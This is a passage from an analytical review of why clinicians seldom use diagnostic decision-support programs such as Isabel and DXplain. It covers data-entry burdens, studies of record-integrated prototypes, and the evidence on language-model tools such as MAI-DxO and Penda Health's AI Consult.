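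There is even less evidence on liability. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* calls the clinician who uses Isabel a "learned intermediary", a legal term for a professional who stands between a product and the patient. On that view, the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. A stored list of the program's suggestions could hurt a doctor who dismissed a listed disease that the patient turned out to have, but it could also help a doctor show that they had properly considered a disease. No study of these programs seems to have measured whether either possibility affects their use.

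When Huang and colleagues asked the Danish GPs an open question about what had influenced them, none mentioned liability. But Denmark compensates injured patients without blaming individual doctors, and malpractice suits are practically absent there, so American doctors might well answer differently.

### Price and regulation

Isabel was free until June 2004, when a commercial subsidiary of its charity took over and limited it to subscribers. Price surely affects which hospitals and practices offer the program, but it cannot explain why clinicians ignore a program they already have for free, as in Detroit and Manchester.

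The burdens and benefits also fall on different people. The hospital pays for the subscription, the doctor spends the time, and the patient avoids the error. Doctors gain little personally beyond the occasional diagnosis unless the hospital rewards them for using the program. Education credits are one such reward, but no one has compared hospitals with and without them, so their effect on use is unknown.

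Regulation also mostly affects whether a product reaches clinicians. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from the rules for medical devices if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In principle this favours programs that show their reasons, as DXplain does. The European Union treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device, so it must be certified before it can be sold.

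Certification does not prove that a product helps doctors diagnose better. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in Europe for medical diagnosis. Doctors who used it on rheumatological cases worked faster but were no more accurate.

### Is low use a reasonable choice?

Perhaps doctors seldom use these programs because the programs seldom help. The pooled gain in experiments was small, and DDX-BRO found no measurable benefit to patients. In the children's units, where doctors consulted Isabel only when they were unsure, it led them to add the child's eventual diagnosis in three of 104 cases. At that rate, Isabel would lead a doctor who used it once a week to add a correct diagnosis about three times in two years, and the doctor might not learn that the diagnosis was correct.

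Doctors can also get help elsewhere. One Manchester clinician entered a puzzling rash into Isabel, found its list of possible diagnoses unhelpful and then got the answer from a remote dermatology service. A program has to be better than asking a nearby colleague, but most experiments compare it with no help.

When doctors do use Isabel, they seem to choose suitable patients. The Detroit staff used it most for skin, digestive and general symptoms, which have many possible causes. They rarely used it for injuries, which have standard protocols, or for poisoning, where the cause is often known and a poison centre can advise. In the children's units, 36% of the searches but only 25% of the patient arrivals were between 6 pm and 8 am, when senior help is usually harder to find.

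On present evidence, doctors can reasonably choose not to run a program for every patient, but using it for only one emergency patient in 500, as the Detroit staff did, is harder to defend. In the Swiss emergency departments, 8.4% of patients later had a real change of diagnosis. If a program could help with a tenth of those patients, that would be 0.8% of all patients, four times the share the Detroit staff looked up. Doctors cannot tell in advance which patients these are, so they would have to consult the program much more widely to reach them.

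Most of these clinicians had not learned from experience that the benefit was small. Of the 32 who answered the Detroit survey, 25 had not used Isabel, so any of those 25 who thought it of little use were guessing. The usage studies also predate the results of DDX-BRO, which appeared in 2025. The doctors' guess may still have been roughly right for routine patients.

GPs in the British experiments diagnosed more accurately when suggestions appeared on the screen without their asking. This suggests that some doctors who would never open a separate program can still use its advice, and that clinicians seldom use these systems partly because asking for advice takes work, not only because the benefit is small.

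## What does a consultation demand of the clinician?

To consult a general diagnostic system, a clinician usually has to leave the patient's record, pick out the important findings, type them into a second program and copy anything useful back. With Isabel this probably takes a few minutes, far less than with the programs of the 1980s, but a British GP may have only ten minutes for the whole visit.

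### One search in a busy clinic

Suppose a GP is running late when the man who fell ill after his trip to Thailand comes in. She takes his history, examines him and suspects dengue, but she wants to know what else it could be.

1. She leaves his record, opens the program in a browser and logs in. If the computer is slow or she has forgotten her password, she may give up here.
2. She types in his age and sex, which the record already contains, and the country he visited.
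3. She chooses which findings to enter. He has mentioned about a dozen things, including poor sleep and an old knee injury, and she picks four. She leaves out a swim in a river, which he mentioned only in passing.
4. She puts the findings into terms the program can use. He said that his legs ache, and "leg pain", "calf pain" and "muscle pain" may each produce a different list.
5. She reads perhaps 40 suggestions. Leptospirosis reminds her of the river, so she asks him about it and, ideally, runs the search again.
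6. She goes back to the record and types the same findings a second time, along with the tests she has decided to order.

Every step of a consultation takes time, but the clinician loses information mainly when she chooses and words the findings. If she doesn't enter that the patient went swimming, for example, the program cannot take it into account.

Junior doctors in the English children's units had the most trouble getting into Isabel where they were busiest. According to *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, doctors at the busiest unit, which had two computers, completed 30 of 338 attempts to consult the program (9%). At a quieter unit with three computers, doctors completed 50 of 87 (57%). Doctors complained of slow connections, too few computers and missing passwords for the internet.

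Senior house officers gained the most from Isabel but were also the most likely to abandon a consultation. They completed 63% of the consultations in which they had entered a patient, while the more experienced registrars completed 90%. Hospital computers have presumably improved since 2003.

### What the measured times include

Riches and colleagues collected the published times, which range from under a minute to four hours. They cover different parts of the work:

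| Program | Study published | Time per case | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditel | 1988 | 22 minutes | Running the program on a patient's history, examination and laboratory findings |
| DXplain | 1988 | 30 minutes | The same, for the same patients |
| QMR | 1989 | Up to 240 minutes | Not specified in the review |
| Isabel | 2006, written cases | 6 minutes | Working through the case, entering findings and writing down one's own diagnoses and plans, but not reading Isabel's list |
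| Isabel | 2006, real children | 98 seconds | Reading the list, revising the plans and answering a short survey, but not entering findings |
| Isabel | 2008 | Under 1 minute | Not specified in the review |

The times for Meditel, DXplain and QMR are from obsolete versions. Hammersley and Cooney, who tested Meditel and DXplain on 103 hospital patients, noted that Meditel had the advantage of running on a local PC. Doctors then reached DXplain over a network, which may explain some of the extra eight minutes it took. These times are not a reliable estimate of how long DXplain takes today, and no newer measurement seems to exist.

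The 240 minutes for QMR comes from a study of a consultation service, in which other people used the program and passed its advice to the doctors caring for the patients. The time may therefore include studying the patient's chart and preparing the advice, as well as using the program.

The two Isabel figures from 2006 cover different parts of a consultation. The paediatric paper describes its 98 seconds as the consultation time, but timing started only when the suggestions appeared. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* reports a median of six minutes before the list of suggestions appeared and one minute after. Consultants took about five minutes before and 42 seconds after, while medical students took more than eight and a half minutes before and nearly four minutes after. Isabel took less than two seconds to produce the list.

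The same paper compares Isabel's total of seven minutes with 30 minutes in the earlier experiment on Iliad and QMR, where people spent eight minutes on a case unaided and another 22 with the program. Quicker data entry probably explains much of the difference. But the Isabel cases were only 150 to 200 words long, and some were easy, while the earlier experiment used only difficult ones.

In ordinary use, a doctor does not have to type out a full plan before seeing Isabel's suggestions, so a search should take less than seven minutes. But none of these studies timed the whole process, from leaving the record to finishing the notes. Even three minutes would be almost a third of a ten-minute appointment.

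### Why choosing findings takes skill

Two doctors can enter different findings for the same patient without either making a mistake. Suppose one GP types "fever, headache, low platelets" for the traveller, and another types "fever, calf pain, red eyes". He has all five findings. The first set suggests dengue and the second leptospirosis, so the program will probably list different diseases first. Each GP may also have picked findings that fit a diagnosis already in mind, and the program will then tend to confirm it.

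Studies disagree about how much Isabel's suggestions depend on the user. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, users typed markedly different search terms for the same case, but the suggestions "did not seem to vary noticeably", which was an impression rather than a count. The paper attributes the similarity partly to a thesaurus that turns medical slang into standard terms. In the later Swiss test, which did use counts, two investigators often succeeded on different cases. Both results could be right, since two similar lists can still differ on the one disease that matters.

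Entering every finding is not a good solution. The rare-disease patients in *Cracking the code* had a median of seven symptoms and as many as 18, and some took up to 16 drugs. Isabel received all of this unfiltered, and its top suggestions seldom matched those of the specialists. Filtering the findings first takes judgement about which are important, and inexperienced doctors lack that judgement. Riches and colleagues report that inexperienced users tend to enter more data.

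### Fixed terms and free text

QMR, Iliad and GIDEON require users to choose findings from a fixed vocabulary. This gives each term one meaning and lets users record clearly that a finding is absent. It also makes two people more likely to enter the same patient's findings in the same way, though earlier research on QMR found that users still differed.

The drawback is that finding the right term takes time. According to *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, entering a case in a program's own vocabulary often took more than 15 minutes, which was one reason doctors seldom used such programs. Isabel's developers chose free text to avoid the problem, accepting that differences in wording might make the suggestions less accurate.

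Free text saves the doctor a search through menus, but the software then has to interpret it. If it misreads "no fever" as fever, the doctor may not notice, because the list of diagnoses will still look plausible. With a menu, the doctor at least sees which finding the program has recorded.

### Early advice and empty records

A list of possible diagnoses seems to help most before the doctor has settled on one. Kostopoulou and colleagues describe earlier research in which GPs thought aloud after reading a short description of a patient and their main complaint. Those who did not mention cancer at that point were less likely to diagnose it later or to refer the patient to a specialist. This finding alone doesn't show that an early reminder would help, because GPs who think of cancer early may simply be better at diagnosing it.

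Experiments provide stronger evidence. Besides the British trial with simulated patients, a randomised trial in Greece found that family physicians diagnosed more accurately when given early suggestions (Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues, 2015, *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*).

A program has very little information at the start of a visit. It may have the patient's age, sex, past illnesses and main complaint, but if the complaint is abdominal pain, these details leave dozens of possible diseases. Ten minutes later it could produce a much better list, but by then the doctor may have stopped considering other diagnoses.

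The timing of doctors' note-taking makes this worse. In the London simulation with actors, when GPs used their ordinary record, 73.5% of the 34 recorded information only at the end of the consultation. A program that relied on the record would have had almost no information until the GP had reached a diagnosis. Kostopoulou and colleagues add that notes written so late may be biased towards the final diagnosis. If so, a program that used them would be likely to suggest the same diagnosis as the doctor.

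### Suggestions inside the GP's record

The prototype that Kostopoulou and colleagues tested in that simulation was meant to deal with the timing problem. It was part of Vision, a commercial record system. As soon as the GP entered the reason for the visit, a list of 16 to 22 possible diagnoses appeared, grouped into common, uncommon and rare.

The GP could then record symptoms by typing the first few letters or by using a checklist. For a patient with abdominal pain, typing "vo" brought up "vomiting". Clicking on a suggested disease opened a checklist of its symptoms and signs, which the GP could mark as present or absent. The program reordered the suggested diseases after each entry and copied everything into the patient's record at the end, so the GP didn't have to type it again.

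| | Usual record | Record with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working diagnosis | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among all those the GP listed | 58.8% | 67.6% |
| Appropriate management | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Symptoms and signs coded per visit | 1.6 | 12.4 |
| Average length of visit | 13.7 minutes | 14.4 minutes |

The odds ratio for a correct working diagnosis was 1.41 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.77). GPs also felt slightly more certain of their diagnoses with the prototype (8.0 out of 10, compared with 7.6). This is some evidence that a list of about 20 diseases does not leave doctors confused.

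The difference in visit length was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval extends to an extra 1.7 minutes per patient, which would add about 25 minutes to a morning with 15 patients.

The experiment was a good test of showing a sensible list of possible diagnoses early, but it doesn't show that a program could produce such a list for any patient. The prototype covered only chest pain, abdominal pain and breathlessness. Two academic GPs had written a list for each of the 12 scenarios in advance, and the researchers merged these with suggestions from DXplain and Isabel.

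The GPs always used the prototype in their second session, so practice may also have helped them. Kostopoulou and colleagues looked for improvement within each session and found none that was statistically significant. But they estimated that in the first session the odds of a correct diagnosis rose 10% with each new patient. If that rise was real and carried over to the second session, it could explain the whole gain.

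### What the GPs and the actors thought

Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou (2017), in *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, interviewed the GPs after each session. Before trying the prototype, only eight of the 34 thought such a tool would have helped with the patients they had just seen. Afterwards, 25 said it had helped with at least some patients. Sixteen said it had reminded them to ask important or more targeted questions; one GP would otherwise have forgotten to ask about blood in the stool. Such reminders are useful because a list of diseases alone cannot supply a finding that the doctor never looked for.

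The GPs complained most about entering data during the conversation. Half felt that the prototype had changed how they ran a consultation, and eight worried about losing eye contact. Although the list appeared at the start of the visit, one GP had already settled on a diagnosis by then and said that it "slowed me down".

Thirteen GPs thought their visits took longer, mainly because they had to search for the right code for each symptom. Their average visit did lengthen, from 13.5 to 15.5 minutes, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They felt that free text was faster, and one asked, "Why can't the system analyse free text?"

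The actors also noticed the change, commenting on the GP looking at the computer after 15% of visits with the prototype and 3% of visits without it. Their satisfaction scores were the same, though a real patient with a frightening symptom might mind more. Porat and colleagues expect these problems to shrink with training and a better screen, which is plausible because the GPs had used the prototype for only one session.

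Kostopoulou and colleagues hope that fuller records will encourage GPs to adopt such a system. But researchers and the next doctor get much of the benefit of coded symptoms, while the GP seeing the patient does the extra work.

### Links between commercial systems and records

Developers have been connecting diagnostic programs to patient records for decades. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* cites a 1994 paper on a record system linked to QMR and a 1996 paper on connecting DXplain to a clinical information system. It reports that such attempts were sporadic, mainly because it was hard to turn a doctor's account of a patient into separate, coded findings.

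By 2006, Isabel had an interface that, according to the same paper, had been tested with four commercial record systems. The paper doesn't report the results, and two of its authors held shares in Isabel Healthcare by then. The company still offers connections to electronic health records. This is good evidence that a link is technically possible, but not that doctors with a link search faster, search more often or make better diagnoses.

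There has been very little independent evaluation of diagnostic tools linked to patient records. According to *Evaluation of a diagnostic tool prototype for primary care (V1)*, the Health Research Authority's summary of the London study, no earlier study had evaluated a diagnostic tool seamlessly integrated with a commercial record system. No published study appears to have compared linked and stand-alone versions of Isabel or DXplain since then. It is unclear how many hospitals have connected DXplain to their records.

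A link to the patient's record can transfer only what the record already contains. It can easily supply age and sex, and perhaps test results and current drugs, but somebody still has to enter today's symptoms if the doctor has not yet written them down. The nurses in DDX-BRO saved the residents about as much typing as a basic link would, and the residents still had to choose and enter most of the findings.

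Patients could do some of this work while they wait. In *Diagnostic Performance, Triage Safety, and Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System* (2023), Määttä, Lindell and colleagues asked patients in a Finnish emergency department to describe their symptoms on a tablet, using the program Klinik Access. The 248 patients in the analysis entered a median of five symptoms. Users gave the program an average usability score of 78 out of 100, which is good. But people who arrived by ambulance, needed immediate care or had cognitive impairments did not take part.

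The program listed the exact diagnosis for 97 of 213 patients (45.5%) and a close match for another 27. The researchers attributed 34 of the 89 misses to patients giving inadequate answers or choosing the wrong part of the body. Having patients enter the findings therefore spares the doctor that task, but it still takes skill. Staff did not use the answers in this study, so it is unknown whether they would have saved time in practice. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the program.

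### Has faster entry led to more use?

Faster data entry has made it practical to consult a program during a visit, but doctors still seldom do, as the low use of Isabel in Detroit and Manchester shows. A 30-minute search is reason enough not to use a program, but other reasons matter more once a search takes only a few minutes.

Whether clinicians use a program seems to depend more on prompting than on speed. In the study by Hautz and colleagues, nurses reminded the residents, who used Isabel for 93% of the patients in the Isabel periods. Patients stayed in the emergency department for a median of 4.5 hours in the Isabel periods and 4.7 hours in the others. The program clearly did not cause long delays, though a few extra minutes of a doctor's time would hardly show up in a stay of that length.

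In the trial's periods without Isabel, residents reported using another diagnostic program on their own initiative for 20 of 645 patients (3%). That is about 15 times the 0.2% rate in Detroit, but these patients had symptoms that are hard to diagnose, and the residents knew they were in a study of diagnosis.

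## Do language models remove the obstacles?

Language models remove most of the typing, and the best of them diagnose hard written cases more accurately than general physicians. Trials have not yet shown that patients do better when clinicians use them. Clinicians at a chain of Kenyan clinics consulted a language model far more often than the Detroit staff consulted Isabel, but they tended to skip it when they felt confident.

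### Data entry

A language model accepts a case in ordinary prose, so nobody has to look up terms in a fixed vocabulary. DXplain's developers, Feldman and colleagues, compared their program with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 written cases. They entered the text directly into the language models. For DXplain, two of the developers had to take the findings that other physicians had marked and translate them into the program's terms.

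A link to the patient's record saves even more work. Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It reads the notes, vital signs and test results that the clinician has already entered in the record. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice in the first version, but in the second it appears automatically.

A model that reads the record still depends on what someone wrote in it, but it can prompt the clinician to look for more. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a Nairobi clinician who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool, AI Consult, recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

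One news story is weak evidence of how often this happens. But the alert led the clinician to a finding she had not collected, which is a kind of help that a bare list of diseases doesn't give. The alert has to arrive before the patient leaves, which is a problem when doctors write their notes at the end of the visit.

### DXplain against two models from 2024

The 36 cases come from the 1999 experiment on Iliad and QMR. As far as Feldman and colleagues could tell, nobody had published them, so the language models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. This is an advantage over most tests of this kind, which use cases from journals. The researchers asked each model for at least 25 diagnoses and compared these with DXplain's top 25.

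| Cases (of 36) with the correct diagnosis | DXplain, all findings | DXplain, relevant findings only | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 25, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the top 25, without them | 20 (56%) | 18 (50%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |
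| In the top five, without them | 10 (28%) | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |

None of the differences between DXplain and the models was statistically significant. For the top 25 diagnoses, p was 0.36 against ChatGPT-4 and 0.19 against Gemini with laboratory results, and 0.09 and 0.08 without them. The results are therefore consistent with either a modest lead for DXplain or no lead.

DXplain's best score, 72%, also required the most work. Doctors normally enter only the findings they think relevant, and with those DXplain scored 64%, the same as ChatGPT-4. The 72% is a better guide to how DXplain might perform if software entered the whole record.

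Feldman and colleagues tested the models in March 2024, and both have long been superseded, so the comparison is poor evidence about what a doctor should use now. It does show that the two kinds of program miss different cases. Counting every version of the input the researchers tried, DXplain missed nine of the 36 diagnoses, and the language models between them listed six of those. Together the three programs found 33, but a doctor would have had to read up to 75 suggestions per case to get that result.

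### How accurate are newer models?

Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through a case in steps, as a doctor would. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an early version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and the doctor or program can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

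A separate language model holds the full case file and releases a finding only on request. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the model invents a result that fits the case, because "not available" would hint that ordering the test was a mistake. Another model scores the final diagnosis from one to five. A four or five counts as correct, meaning the core disease is right and treatment would stay largely the same. The evaluation also adds up the price of everything ordered.

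In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles:

- The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases.
- The second picks up to three tests per round that would best separate them.
- The third argues against the leading diagnosis.
- The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- The fifth checks the work for errors and inconsistencies.

| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
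|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, the five roles improved cost more than accuracy. On its own, o3 was already right in nearly 79% of cases, but it ordered more than two and a half times as much testing as the physicians. People had feared that the older systems would lead to excessive testing because they gave long lists of diagnoses, but it also occurred with o3, which gives a single answer. The roles raised accuracy more in other models, by an average of 11 percentage points across several companies' products.

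The physicians' 20% probably exaggerated the gap. In the final study, published in *Science* in October 2026, the general physicians could use textbooks and the internet, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives their score as 36.1%, compared with 83.2% for MAI-DxO. On a second set of 325 emergency admissions, physicians scored 46.8% and MAI-DxO 80.3%. MAI-DxO's lead was smaller but still very large on these emergency cases, which matter more for ordinary practice.

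In one case, the extra roles helped MAI-DxO find a diagnosis that GPT-5 alone missed. A patient had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and teeth that loosened and fell out. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) recounts that GPT-5 on its own ran several tests for nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

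One fair objection to the test is that the model holding the case file answers every question promptly and in clinical language, whereas a patient may be confused, frightened or wrong. Journal cases are also hard in an unusual way, and general physicians would send many of these patients to a specialist. The models may have been trained on some of the older cases, which is partly why Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent as a separate test set. Using one model to mark another is probably not a serious flaw, because physicians who marked a sample themselves mostly agreed with the automatic marks, with a kappa of 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'.

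Another *Science* study, from April 2026, used real emergency patients as well as written cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston graded diagnoses by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model older than o3, at three points from triage to admission. The model matched and often outperformed the doctors. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), such models may be most useful early in care, when information is limited. If that holds up, it would matter less that a program has little information when its advice would help most. epocrates still recommends treating the models as an adjunct until someone has tested them prospectively.

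These results make the comparison with DXplain out of date. The studies used different cases and rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but naming the exact disease in 80% of hard cases is much harder than including it in a list of 25 diagnoses.

### Shorter lists

MAI-DxO gives one final diagnosis, while Isabel lists about 40. By the definition of precision used for the older programs, MAI-DxO's precision on the journal cases is 83%, compared with less than 3% for a list of 40 that contains the correct disease. Much of that difference arises because MAI-DxO could order tests before answering, whereas Isabel uses only what the doctor types in.

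Even without test results, a language model can probably give a much shorter list with little loss of accuracy. When asked for 25 diseases, ChatGPT-4 had the correct diagnosis in its top five in 36% of the DXplain cases and in its top 25 in 64%. But Feldman and colleagues mention that another researcher, Rutledge, ran the same 36 cases through ChatGPT-4 and found the correct diagnosis in the top six in 61%. Rutledge may have used a different prompt or version of the model, so this is only weak evidence that asking for 25 diseases produces a badly ordered list, and that a doctor who wants a few good suggestions may do better to ask for only a few.

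The Kenyan clinicians also preferred short feedback. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied the first version of AI Consult, which offered feedback in several paragraphs or in one. Penda added the one-paragraph form after clinicians complained about length. Clinicians chose it in 61% of their requests and the long form in 15%.

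However, a short answer is less useful as a reminder if it leaves out a dangerous alternative. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which Rao and colleagues tested 21 language models on five parts of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the possible diagnoses. Each model's overall score is the area of a five-sided figure with one corner for each part, so weakness on one part lowers the score even if the model's final diagnoses are excellent.

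This does not contradict the MAI-DxO result. Full marks are harder to get on a differential diagnosis, which comes earlier and has several right answers, than on a final diagnosis, which comes after the tests and has only one. But DXplain and Isabel were built to supply differentials, and a high score on final diagnoses does not guarantee a good differential.

### Do clinicians diagnose better with a model?

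A model can outperform doctors when tested alone but help them little when they use it. In ALLIANCE, the 2026 trial of Prof. Valmed, 82 physicians used either that tool or ordinary search, and the tool improved only their speed. Faster work matters because lack of time is one reason doctors avoid these programs. Ordinary search was also a stricter comparison than the usual one, in which doctors get no help. With 82 physicians, the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as those the older programs produced.

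The best positive result comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a quality improvement study of 39,849 patient visits at Penda's clinics. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the surveyed clinicians who had the tool said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial.

Those are large effects in everyday practice. By the study's estimate, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda, or roughly one visit in 18, given that the company had about 258,000 visits in eight months of 2024. No general diagnostic system of the older kind has a comparable result in ordinary patients. However, the tool had to fit the way the clinics ran, and Penda had to encourage its staff to use it.

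The same figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits, whereas in English general practice 4.3% of consultations involved a missed diagnostic opportunity. Penda's clinicians may make more mistakes than English GPs, but the reviewers probably also counted faults that had no consequences. If so, a tool that improves the notes could reduce the number of errors they counted without changing what happens to many patients.

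### The randomised trial in Nairobi

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients benefit. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the second version of AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work that GPs do elsewhere. Between April and July 2025 the trial enrolled 9,691 patients, most with fevers, infections and other everyday complaints.

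The tool checked the notes as the officer typed and showed a signal that ranged from green (no problem) through yellow to red (a critical problem). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits with unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses, wrong prescriptions and death.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers reversed the direction of the result, giving an odds ratio of 0.77 in favour of the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjusting was reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 of its 1,489 patients in the AI group and another had 90 of 675. Still, this is weak evidence of a benefit, because the benefit appeared only after adjustment and was not statistically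 significant.

Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic. Detecting a modest change in rare events such as death and hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients. Like the Swiss trial of Isabel, this trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

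The care recorded in the notes did improve. When a panel of family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, the officers with AI Consult were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74; 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). Their treatment plans were also better (1.71; 1.25 to 2.34). Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

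The trial supports the earlier finding of fewer errors and suggests why the reduction did not produce a clear benefit. If a third of visits contain a diagnostic error but only 2% of treatments fail, most of the errors reviewers find do no visible harm within two weeks. Many of these patients had infections that clear up whatever the diagnosis. A tool could have more effect on sicker patients or over a longer period, but no trial has shown this yet.

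### Do clinicians follow the advice?

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts in the Nairobi trial and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these visits, followed part of it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts judged the officer's decision clinically justified in 28.4% of cases.

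This is the clearest evidence that good advice can go unused even when it arrives at the right moment and requires no typing. It is consistent with the Danish experiment, in which GPs gave an AI result too little weight. It may also explain part of the trial's main result, since red alerts were meant for the most serious problems. But an officer might have had unrecorded reasons for not following the advice, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test, and the experts would not have known about them.

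### Will clinicians ask for advice?

While AI Consult still required a click, clinicians' use of it rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Overall, they used it in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%) from February to October 2024. The Detroit emergency staff used Isabel for 0.2% of patients over six months.

The language model probably explains only part of this difference. AI Consult was built into the patient record, so clinicians did not have to enter findings separately. It also advised on treatment, which every patient needs, while Isabel is useful mainly when the diagnosis is in doubt. Penda trained its staff repeatedly (one clinician mentioned more than three sessions) and had colleagues encourage each other. Many clinical officers also have no senior doctor to consult. Thirteen interviewees said the tool saved them the time of seeking a colleague's opinion, but nine thought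 it could lengthen the visit.

Physicians in a well-staffed hospital might therefore use such a tool much less. To find out, researchers would need to compare the share of patients for whom physicians use a language model. Isabel's registration figures show why counting the physicians who have ever tried one would not be enough.

Some of the old reasons for not using a program persisted in Kenya. Clinicians were likely to skip AI Consult if the case looked familiar, and Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfidence will limit the use of any tool that runs only on request. Penda made the second version automatic for this reason. Slow internet connections caused delays, as they had in the English children's units 20 years earlier. The model sometimes recommended drugs that were unavailable in Kenya or departed from national guidelines, and it once classed a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.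 Of the ratings that clinicians gave, 99.5% were favourable, but they rated fewer than a third of the answers.

It is harder to judge whether language models remove the obstacle of trust. Feldman and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same case, state falsehoods and fail to show how it reached a diagnosis. They are right that DXplain's explanations help a doctor check its answers, but they also have an interest in defending DXplain because it is their product. The explanations evidently did not make it popular.

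### Combining the two kinds of program

Isabel Healthcare added ChatGPT to its professional product in October 2025. The doctor enters the findings and gets Isabel's list as before, then selects two to five diseases from it. ChatGPT explains what each disease is or compares their symptoms, tests, treatments and prognoses. Isabel Healthcare stresses that ChatGPT does not create the list. An individual subscription costs $199 a year with these functions and $149 without them.

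This design limits the harm that a false statement from ChatGPT can do, because ChatGPT cannot add an invented diagnosis. But the main obstacles remain. The doctor still has to open Isabel, enter the findings and pick a few diseases out of perhaps 40. If the correct one is in 25th place and the doctor doesn't recognise it as a possibility, the doctor won't ask ChatGPT to explain it. The comparison may help a doctor decide what to do next, which a bare list does poorly, but the company offers no evidence that it improves diagnosis.

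DXplain's developers want to use a language model to read the notes and enter the findings. Their preliminary work suggests that a model can reliably extract findings from prose and translate them into DXplain's vocabulary. DXplain could then run in the background and alert the doctor when the findings strongly support a disease that isn't on the patient's problem list, much as prescribing software warns of drug interactions. Doctors would no longer have to enter the findings or ask for help. DXplain's higher score when given all findings is encouraging, but alerts would have to be rare and usually right, and nobody has reported a trial.

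*Counting Clues* offers a small test of the same division of labour. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o pick five findings from each of 719 exam questions about diagnosis, and then scored the five possible answers with a simple form of Bayes' rule:

score of disease d = C(d) × [C(d, x₁) ÷ C(d)] × … × [C(d, x₅) ÷ C(d)]

Here C(d) is how often the disease's name occurs in a huge collection of text, and C(d, x₁) is how often it occurs near the first finding. The calculation resembles GIDEON's, but it counts mentions in text instead of patients. It gave the correct answer for 46.7% of questions, compared with 20% for guessing. OLMo, a small language model trained on the same text, got 44.1%.

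Both methods are far weaker than current models, so their scores matter less than the overlap between their correct answers. Both were right on 24.8% of questions, compared with the 20.6% expected if their correct answers were independent, and at least one was right on 66%. A simple combination of the two reached only 47.3%, because it had to choose one answer and often chose the wrong one. When both methods gave the same answer, that answer was right 64.7% of the time.

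A hybrid that shows the doctor both answers would keep more of that advantage than one that merges them, but its list would be longer. Exam questions are an easy test for any of these programs because someone has already chosen which facts to include. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft's health AI unit, made the same complaint about earlier tests, saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His team plans to test MAI-DxO next on triage in the emergency waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess.
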